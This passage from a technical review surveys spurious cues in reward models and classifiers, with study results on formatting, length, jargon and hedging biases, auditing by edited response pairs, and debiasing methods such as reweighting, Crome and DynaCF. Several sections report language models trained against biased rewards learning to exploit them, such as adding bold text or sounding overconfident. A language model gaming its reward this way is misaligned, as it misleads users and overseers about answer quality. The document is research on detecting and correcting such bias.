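Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-*n* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained with both kinds of biased pair. As *n* grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs.

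Training the language model had a larger effect. The researchers started from a model that rarely used bold text and compared three methods. Offline DPO trains once on pairs made from the starting model's responses. Iterative DPO repeats this with new responses from the updated model. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, also scores new responses as training proceeds. The last row shows an earlier model from the open-source project RLHFlow, whose reward model was trained without deliberately biased pairs.

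| Model | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval win rate | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |

One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on 60,000. Formatting increased further in later rounds because the updated model wrote more formatted responses, which the reward model scored higher. The RLHFlow model used bold text even more often, so ordinary preference data can have the same effect as deliberately biased pairs.

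The AlpacaEval win rate more than tripled under iterative DPO, while maths and coding scores barely changed. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and this version of the win rate adjusts for length but not for bold text or lists. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect GPT-4's formatting preferences. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred response B to response A, but chose A once it had bold text.

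### Comparing reward models with people

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result for an edited pair. That standard is too strict, because format can be part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a reward model should score the numbered version higher if readers find the steps useful. The model relies on a shortcut only to the extent that it favors a feature more strongly than people do.

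Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured both. They tested four reward models on five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature they made 100 pairs that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. With *m_i* = 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair *i*, and *h_i* = 1 if most people do, they calculated

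$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i |m_i-h_i|$$

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about the same rate as people. The models therefore favoured jargon more than people did, but not structure, whereas comparing their rates with 50% would suggest a heavy bias towards structure and none towards jargon.

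The miscalibration rate measures disagreement on individual pairs, which can be high even when the average preferences are similar. Reward models chose the more agreeable response slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human judgements. On length, the agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Such noise inflates miscalibration, but it tends to pull the human preference rate towards 50%, so it can't easily explain why people chose the longer version so rarely. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate on length is roughly 25% to 44%, well below 60.1%.

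Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, the reward models preferred jargon 47.5% of the time, which is closer to that figure than to the 20.9% of people who preferred it. Jargon was probably chosen more often in the training data because in ordinary responses it often accompanies expertise, which people value. Editing separates the two, and people dislike the jargon itself.

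Three commercial language models used as judges had a different weakness, preferring the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Findings from an audit of a reward model therefore don't apply to a language model doing the same job.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, where a longer solution is no more correct than a short one. They paired each wrong answer with a correct answer averaging 171 words, and then with a wordier version averaging 477. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, did worse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct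 one.

This experiment uses correctness instead of human ratings. That works well for maths, where readers would presumably reject a wrong answer whatever its length, but it doesn't show how much detail people want in other kinds of response.

Fein and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the stock phrase "The answer is" to a hedged opening ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is"). When the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, but a wrong answer that expresses doubt is usually better than one that doesn't. Training a language model with such a reward would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

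### When style and correctness conflict

The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether reward models favor style over correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the incorrect response has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs.

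*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results for three reward models on this benchmark and on the unedited responses in RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
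| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF (70 billion) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Only FsfairX seems to depend on length on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench the accuracy of all three reward models falls to about chance when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The answers in each RewardBench pair may differ so much in quality that a reward model picks the better one despite its stylistic bias. The errors in RM-Bench are subtler, so style has more influence. A small accuracy gap between pairs with longer winners and pairs with shorter winners in unedited data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model ignores length.

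Real votes can supply conflicting pairs without any rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. However, selecting only votes against the longer response also selects careless votes, and a reward model that favoured length as often as people do would still get many of these pairs wrong. The test is therefore better for comparing reward models than for measuring how biased each one is.

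### Whether the opening carries the preference

If a reward model relied mostly on stock openings, it should learn nearly as much from the start of each response as from the whole. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on shortened responses and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
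|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half of a response was enough to match or nearly match full responses on all four datasets, but half a response is much more than an opening phrase. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, accuracy averaged 88% with full responses and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing scores 50%, so the first tenth accounts for a little over half of the accuracy above chance. That is a lot for so little text, but it doesn't show that most of the preference is in the first few words.

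The result also doesn't show that the early signal is a shortcut. Many good responses state the answer first, and the pattern holds for SHP, whose responses don't come from language models with stock openings. Length could also contribute, because cutting every response to the same percentage leaves the longer response longer. Cutting all responses to the same number of words would remove that cue.

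Editing the opening of a response is a more direct test, as in the experiments with "Sure" and "I'm not entirely sure". *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) applies this test to identity by adding "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of an otherwise unchanged response and checking whether the reward changes. Few real responses begin that way, so the test shows more about what a reward model is sensitive to than about the responses it scores in use.

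### Auditing a reward model with surface edits

These studies suggest a general procedure:

1. **Choose the features.** Start with those that differ between chosen and rejected responses in the training data.
2. **Edit one feature and keep the content.** Simple rules can remove bold text, emojis or an opening phrase. Changing length or tone usually requires a language model.
3. **Check the edits.** Facts, numbers and code should stay the same, and other surface features should change as little as possible.
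4. **Score both versions.** Record how much the reward changes and how often the preferred response changes.
5. **Show the same pairs to people.** Use several raters per pair, allow ties, and don't tell them which feature changed.
6. **Compare the two preference rates**, with confidence intervals, and count the pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

When a language model does the editing, its own style can become a cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this risk by rewriting twice. To test length, they have the language model lengthen a response and then shorten the result, and they compare the two rewritten versions, which both carry traces of the rewriter. As with edited X-rays, a rewrite that changes no particular feature is a useful control.

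For step 4, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, compare the chosen response *y*⁺ and an edited copy *y*ᶜᶠ with the same rejected response *y*⁻:

$$m=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-),\qquad m^{\text{cf}}=r(x,y^{\text{cf}})-r(x,y^-)$$

The change in margin is |*m* − *m*ᶜᶠ|, and the preference flips if *m* is positive and *m*ᶜᶠ is negative. Both measures are useful because a large change in margin may not flip an easy pair, while a small one can flip a close pair. Liu and colleagues also point out that a longer or better-formatted chosen response does no harm if the preference remains after the difference in style is removed.

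A list of features made in advance will miss some that affect a reward model's scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one response to another, then tests each suggestion with two edits. Adding the feature to the losing response should raise its score, and removing it from the winning response should lower that response's score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model, compared with 41% to 48% for the best version of the trained explainer. A plausible explanation of a reward model's preference is therefore more likely to fail these tests than pass them, though some failures may come from poor edits.

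### A benchmark that survived paraphrasing

Surface checks don't always find a problem. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of responses to test whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, following a list of the user's needs for the chosen one and deliberately avoiding those needs for the rejected one. The different instructions could easily have produced two recognisable styles, so the researchers ran three checks.

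They first measured word overlap using ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The two responses in a pair scored 0.39 to 0.41 against each other. Chosen responses overlapped more with the list of needs (0.30 to 0.34) than rejected ones did (0.18 to 0.21), as expected if the chosen responses address those needs.

The researchers then had another language model paraphrase every response. The accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the reward models did not depend on exact wording.

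In the last, less reassuring check, simple classifiers that saw only common function words, or only measures such as length and punctuation, identified chosen responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, and the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% in the paraphrase test. Ma and colleagues still take the classifiers' results as a sign that style alone is not a reliable guide. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark's own pairs, so the reward models are not necessarily using the same cues.

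Paraphrasing can't show conclusively whether a reward model relies on style, because much of a response's style can survive it, as Sun and colleagues found with chatbots. The benchmark's accuracy figures also vary between tests. One Skywork reward model averages about 68.5% in the main results but 62.0% on the original responses in the paraphrase test, and this gap is larger than any that paraphrasing produced.

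Given the checks, a template or stock phrase is unlikely to explain the reward models' scores, but broader style may contribute modestly. Splitting the pairs by whether the style classifiers get them right, as Gururangan and colleagues did with their hypothesis-only classifier, would help measure this contribution.

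## Breaking the link between source and label

A developer who controls data collection can gather examples of every label from every source. Someone with a finished dataset can edit or reweight it, but must know the artifact or each example's source. Methods that change training usually need source records too, and they depend on more assumptions.

### Collecting the data

Ideally, every source has the same mix of labels. One hospital can supply ten times as many X-rays as another without becoming a clue to the label, as long as the same share of each hospital's X-rays shows the disease. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in the data from two hospitals, their network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. If equal rates aren't possible, having some examples of each label from each source still helps, because reweighting and adjustment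 both depend on them.

For preference data, the simplest precaution is to have one model generate both responses in a pair, as *More is Less* did for its safest training set and IsoVRBench does for most of its alterations. A dataset can still include many generators if no pair mixes them, because any fixed bonus for a generator then applies to both responses and cancels out. But the reward model learns little about how different generators' responses compare.

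If a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, a model can't infer the rater from the prompt. Random assignment isn't always practical, since a beginner may be unable to judge a medical answer. The developer can still give doctors some ordinary prompts and give other raters the medical prompts they can judge, so that both groups rate both kinds of prompt.

Varied raters may help even when nobody knows which features are spurious. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that the features all raters use can be recovered if the raters differ enough and each one's score is a weighted sum of underlying features. Those shared features are the right ones only if every rater uses everything that matters and no spurious feature sways them all. If every rater likes long answers, for example, the method cannot distinguish length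 from a real part of quality. The experiments cover an easier case, in which the developer can already measure the spurious feature.

Recording the source of each example during collection makes sense whatever the design. For an X-ray, that means the hospital, department, device and date. For a preference pair, it means the generators and their versions, the rater, and the instructions the rater followed. Developers often can't reconstruct these details later, as Rafferty and Rajan found with public X-ray collections.

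### Editing or reweighting the data

A developer who knows which artifact reveals the source can remove it or make it the same across sources, for example by trimming silence from recordings or running the same text extractor on every web page. These edits rarely hide the source completely. Mansour and Heckel's classifier still identified the source of texts more accurately than chance after a language model had reworded them and removed most of their formatting.

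*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) automates the editing with a learned "lens" that alters small parts of each picture. Adding a watermark shortcut to ImageNet training pictures lowered accuracy on clean test pictures from 78.9% to 52.4%. The lens raised it to 61.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. With no shortcut in the training pictures, accuracy was 76.1% with the lens, so it may do slight harm in that case. The lens also works better on some marks than others. Repainting a coloured dot is enough when the dot's colour indicates the class, but not when its position does.

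Deleting every marked example is simpler, but Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the examples' useful content, a serious loss in a small dataset. They propose adding the mark to training pictures of every class and then continuing to train the existing model. The mark no longer predicts the label, so the model has to rely on other features. Müller and Debus repaired their speech detector in a similar way, though they retrained it. Anders and colleagues' other method needs almost no retraining. It finds the signal for the mark inside the network and suppresses it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

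Reweighting requires knowing the source but not the mark. Each example gets the weight

$$w(s,y)=\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

where *P*(*s*) is the share of examples from source *s*, *P*(*y*) is the share with label *y*, and *P*(*s*, *y*) is the share with both. A combination that is rarer than it would be if source and label were unrelated gets a weight above one. The table applies the formula to Zech and colleagues' two hospitals.

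| Hospital | Label | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | Pneumonia | 14,515 | 0.30 | 4,354 |
| Mount Sinai | No pneumonia | 27,881 | 1.36 | 38,042 |
| NIH | Pneumonia | 1,353 | 8.51 | 11,514 |
| NIH | No pneumonia | 110,767 | 0.91 | 100,606 |

After weighting, pneumonia cases make up 10.3% of each hospital's weighted total, so the source-only AUC is 0.5. However, 1,353 NIH images now make up almost three quarters of the weighted pneumonia cases. The 15,868 pneumonia images therefore carry about as much information as 2,500 equally weighted ones, according to a standard measure of effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

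Subsampling matches the rates by dropping examples. Discarding 108,168 of the NIH images without pneumonia would raise that hospital's rate to Mount Sinai's 34.2%. This keeps every image with pneumonia but only 30% of the whole dataset.

Reweighting examples can lose its effect if a network trains until it fits every example by a wide margin, because gradient descent then approaches the max-margin solution. Alavi (2026) notes in *Peel, Don't Whack* that in a simple linear model this solution depends only on which examples are in the training data, so giving some of them more weight doesn't change it. Stopping training earlier or penalising large parameter values can help.

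Equal label rates across sources also don't remove a cue that works only in combination with the content. In Geva and colleagues' datasets, the writer's identity did not predict the label by itself, but it helped the model interpret what that writer had written.

### Training the model to ignore the source

One approach penalises a model when its internal description of an example reveals the source. A second network, *g*, tries to identify the source from the description *h*(*x*), while the main model minimises

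$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{source}}\big(g(h(x)),s\big)$$

Here *f* predicts the label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The main model does best when it predicts the label well and *g* predicts the source badly.

Predicting the label conflicts with hiding the source when label rates differ between sources. If 80% of one source's examples are positive and only 20% of the other's are, any information that predicts the label also helps predict the source, so a strong penalty on source information removes useful content. Applying the penalty separately to positive and negative examples avoids this conflict. The penalty also needs overlap. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, it stopped helping once each type of prompt had only one objective.

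Some methods instead penalise a model whose heatmap highlights the wrong region. Anders and colleagues warn that this guarantees little, because other researchers have changed a model's heatmaps almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions.

Group-robust training divides the examples into groups by source and label and concentrates on whichever group has the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_{s,y}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid s,y\big]$$

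where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss on one example. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the task is to classify a car's body type as urban or country. The background and an object beside the car each match the body type in 95% of training pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on a test mix like the training data but only 28.4% when both cues were misleading. Group-robust training with labels for both cues raised the second figure to 75.2% and lowered the first to 91.6%. Subsampling the groups to equal size reached 64.8% when both cues misled, but reduced accuracy on the original mix to 71.1%, probably because only one training picture in 400 belonged to the rarest kind.

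Another option is to give the model the source as an explicit input and average it out when making a prediction:

$$p_{\text{adj}}(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(y\mid x,s)\,p(s)$$

This is called backdoor adjustment. It resembles Marty and colleagues' mixture formula, but weights each source by its overall share, *p*(*s*), instead of by its probability given the example, *p*(*s* | *x*).

Clark and colleagues' watermarked cats and dogs show the difference. Take a picture whose content is three times as likely for a cat as for a dog. In their collection, the chance that it shows a dog is 57.1% with the watermark and 7.7% without it. Half of all the pictures carry the mark, so the adjusted probability is

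$$0.5\times0.571+0.5\times0.077=0.324$$

whether or not this picture is marked. That is still higher than the 25% that would be correct if the mark were equally common on both animals. Subtracting the within-source log odds, as in logit correction, gives exactly 25%.

The adjustment requires every source to supply every label, because otherwise *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) cannot be estimated for the missing combination. It also uses combinations that never occurred, such as an X-ray visibly from Mount Sinai with "NIH" as its source. The method works only if the model learns the source's effect from the explicit input and not from marks in the image.

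Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, applied backdoor adjustment to clinical notes from several institutions. The adjusted models gave more stable results when the link between institution and label changed. With simple word features, however, they beat the unadjusted models only when the change favoured the institution that had been in the minority in training.

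### When the source and the label coincide

None of these statistical corrections works if each label comes from a different source, as in DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset. Reweighting would need an infinite weight for any source-label combination that has no examples. Group-robust training can't measure the loss on a group with no examples. A penalty that removed all information about the source would also remove all information about the label.

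The rules "recognise the disease" and "recognise the source" give the same answer on every training example, so no calculation on those examples can determine which rule is right. Alavi similarly argues that two causal accounts of how the data arose can fit the training distribution equally well but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

The information needed to separate source from label has to come from outside the training data, either as new examples or as knowledge about the mark a source leaves. Müller and Debus could repair their speech detector because they knew the watermark, but that fix separates only one mark from the label. A model can still use any other difference between the sources as a shortcut.

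### Corrections for reward models

A developer can rarely list every stylistic cue that a reward model might use. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) therefore presents a method, Crome, that edits the quality of responses instead of their style. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one of them. Crome labels each improved version as better than the original and each worsened one as worse. If the two kinds of rewrite are about equally common, the rewriter's own style doesn't predict the label.

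Improving an answer may also make it longer, so the rewrites alone could still teach a preference for length. Crome counters this with ties. It attaches a pair of answers to an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and trains the reward model to give both the same score. The loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

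where Δ is the difference between the two scores and λ is 1 in the experiments. The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is smallest when Δ is zero.

With the largest base model and Bradley-Terry training, average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for ordinary training, 83.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% for Crome. Across three base models and two training methods, Crome beat RRM on safety and reasoning in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. It was slightly worse on ordinary chat in five of the six, and worse on difficult chat in three.

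The evidence that Crome reduces reliance on style is less striking than its headline scores. On reWordBench, which alters the wording of benchmark questions and answers without changing their meaning, Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its advantage on altered text was also present on the original text. The ties seem to matter, since every version of Crome with ties was more robust than one trained on quality edits alone.

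DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the original pairs and changes how much each one counts. Simple rules strip surface features from the chosen response, and a pair's sensitivity *s_i* is the average change in margin plus a penalty for each edit that flips the preference. Its weight is

$$w_i=\max(0.1,\ 1-s_i)$$

so a pair whose preference depends heavily on style keeps as little as a tenth of its influence.

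On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the weights helped only when the method kept updating them during training. Accuracy was 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% with weights calculated once beforehand, and 50.0% with updated weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that an untrained reward model has not yet developed its shortcuts, so early weights penalise the wrong pairs. DynaCF edits only chosen responses, so it can miss a cue that the model penalises in rejected ones.

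Shinoda and colleagues correct a reward model after training, without changing its weights. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the model scores a new response, they hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. This is meant to estimate the score the response would get if all responses were alike in these respects.

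They compare this neuron correction with two length corrections. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other estimates the effect of length by local regression and subtracts it. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy for these methods and DynaCF.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
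| Qwen3-8B | None | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Neuron correction | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
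| FsfairX | Neuron correction | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

DynaCF has the best combination of results, with clear gains on Hard pairs and almost no loss on Easy ones, though its smaller model only reaches chance on Hard pairs. The neuron correction avoids the losses of the length corrections mainly because it hardly changes anything.

Local regression reversed FsfairX's bias. The corrected model did much better when the right answer was plain than when it was elaborate, while its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Overall accuracy alone would hide this change, while accuracy on only the Hard pairs, where the right answer is plain, would make the correction look like a great success.

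Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label training data for language models, and the neuron correction again had modest effects. Correcting FsfairX raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, while correcting GRM lowered a Gemma model's from 57.2% to 56.6%.

A tie can also correct DPO directly. In Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, a tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ only in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. Some ties teach much more than others. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, training on a tie changes the spurious weights in proportion to

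$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

where *m* is the difference between the scores of the two responses, *d* is the difference in their spurious features, and β is DPO's constant. If the model already scores both responses equally, *m* is zero and the tie teaches nothing. The practical rule is therefore to train on the ties with the largest score differences, which the developer can find by running the model on every candidate.

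They tested the rule on a small Llama model, with test data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. In a hotel recommendation task, seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, were correlated with the better hotel in training. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In another task, safe responses usually contained more emojis in training, and the corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrinks as the selection grows to include most of the available ties.

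These are good results for the selection rule, but the researchers had planted the spurious features and could change them exactly. In ordinary preference data, the hard part is producing two equally good responses, and Moya and colleagues don't solve that problem.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can make it rely more on another. Li and colleagues called this the Whac-A-Mole problem and found it in ImageNet and UrbanCars.

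In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, probably because they came from carton factories' websites. None of the test pictures of cartons have one. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across a wide range of models, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified more cartons correctly with the watermark than without it. Its web training data also include watermarked cartons.

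They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to weaken one cue at a time. The first column of results gives ordinary accuracy. The next two give the drop in overall accuracy and the rise in accuracy on cartons when every picture has the watermark. The last two give the drops in accuracy when the texture or background changes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Texture | Background |
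|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark added at random | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture changed | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background changed | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |

Adding the watermark at random greatly reduced reliance on it, with almost no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues interpret the texture and background rows as evidence that weakening those cues increased reliance on the watermark. This evidence is weak. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points represents three pictures of cartons, and the drop across all classes barely changed.

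UrbanCars gives much stronger evidence because the researchers controlled both cues. The table shows accuracy when the training method had labels for only one cue.

| Training method | Cue with labels | Original mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group-robust | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
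| Group-robust | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

Each method reduced the model's reliance on the labelled cue but made the model much more vulnerable to the other cue. After subsampling by object, for instance, accuracy with a misleading background fell from 82.3% to 32.9%.

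Methods that guess the groups have similar trouble. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then retrains with more weight on the examples that the first model got wrong. After one pass through UrbanCars, the first model depends mostly on the background, so retraining reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the first model depends on both cues about equally, and retraining had the opposite effect.

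Alavi explains the pattern with a linear model in which each feature contributes a fixed amount of evidence. The model classifies an example correctly if

$$s_c+\sum_{\text{agree}}s_j-\sum_{\text{mislead}}s_j>0$$

where *s_c* is the strength of the real feature and *s_j* that of each spurious cue that training still allows. Suppose the real feature has strength 1, the background 0.8 and the object 1.5. If only the object misleads, the total is 1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the answer is right. Removing the background cue leaves 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is now wrong. The background had been compensating for the object.

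Removing the background still improves the worst case, where both cues mislead, by raising the total from −1.3 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although accuracy can fall for particular groups. The UrbanCars results fit this, since accuracy with both cues misleading rose in every row. The model also gives a reason to start with the strongest cue. Removing only the object leaves a worst-case total of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is enough to classify everything correctly.

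Automatic edits add another risk, because some of them change the content while keeping the old label. If the real feature is right with probability *p*, the share of such faulty edits must stay below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

where *R* is the combined log odds of the cues that the edits leave alone. With *p* at 0.9, the limit is 50% if the edits cover every cue, but 12.5% if they miss one that agrees with the label 80% of the time. The limit can vanish when the remaining training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. In one simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. Regularisation restored some tolerance.

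Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit, plus a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for a given picture. On UrbanCars it was 90.8% accurate when both cues were misleading and 96.7% on the original mix. The best method that used labels for both cues reached 89.4% and 89.0%. Last Layer Ensemble doesn't need those labels, but the developer has to know every important cue and have a way to edit it.

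Reward models can fail in the same way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
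| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, since a penalty on length also discourages hedging. The 0.04 rise in confidence supports that, but it seems too small to account for a 15-point loss in accuracy. Some of the loss may come from answers that became too short to be useful, which would be overcorrection.

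Overcorrection is likely whenever a cue is partly informative. Longer answers are sometimes more complete, so a correction that removes every effect of length also removes some evidence of quality. Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they retested the local-regression method on AlpacaEval with five reward models. Across all responses, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

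They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The proof constructs cases that have identical test data but start optimisation from different language models. The same corrected reward model leads to a good outcome in one case and a bad one in another, because each language model produces different responses for the reward model to score.

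This makes most published evidence incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 works on correcting reward models or preference training and found that none reported enough to establish success by their criteria. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests. Twelve reported that the trained language model improved but didn't check enough other features, and the other 13 didn't measure that model's quality at all. DynaCF's benchmark results, for example, can't rule out a new bias that appears only when a language model trains against the reward model.

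### When to keep the source

Source information is sometimes worth keeping, as in the earlier examples of high-priority X-ray orders and services that choose between language models. It is useful if its relationship with the label will hold where the model is used, or if someone can make updates when that relationship changes.

An explicit source input makes updating easier. By the Bayes formula for an ideal predictor, a change in a source's label rate adds

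$$\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y=1\mid s)}{P_{\text{new}}(y=0\mid s)}-\log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(y=1\mid s)}{P_{\text{old}}(y=0\mid s)}$$

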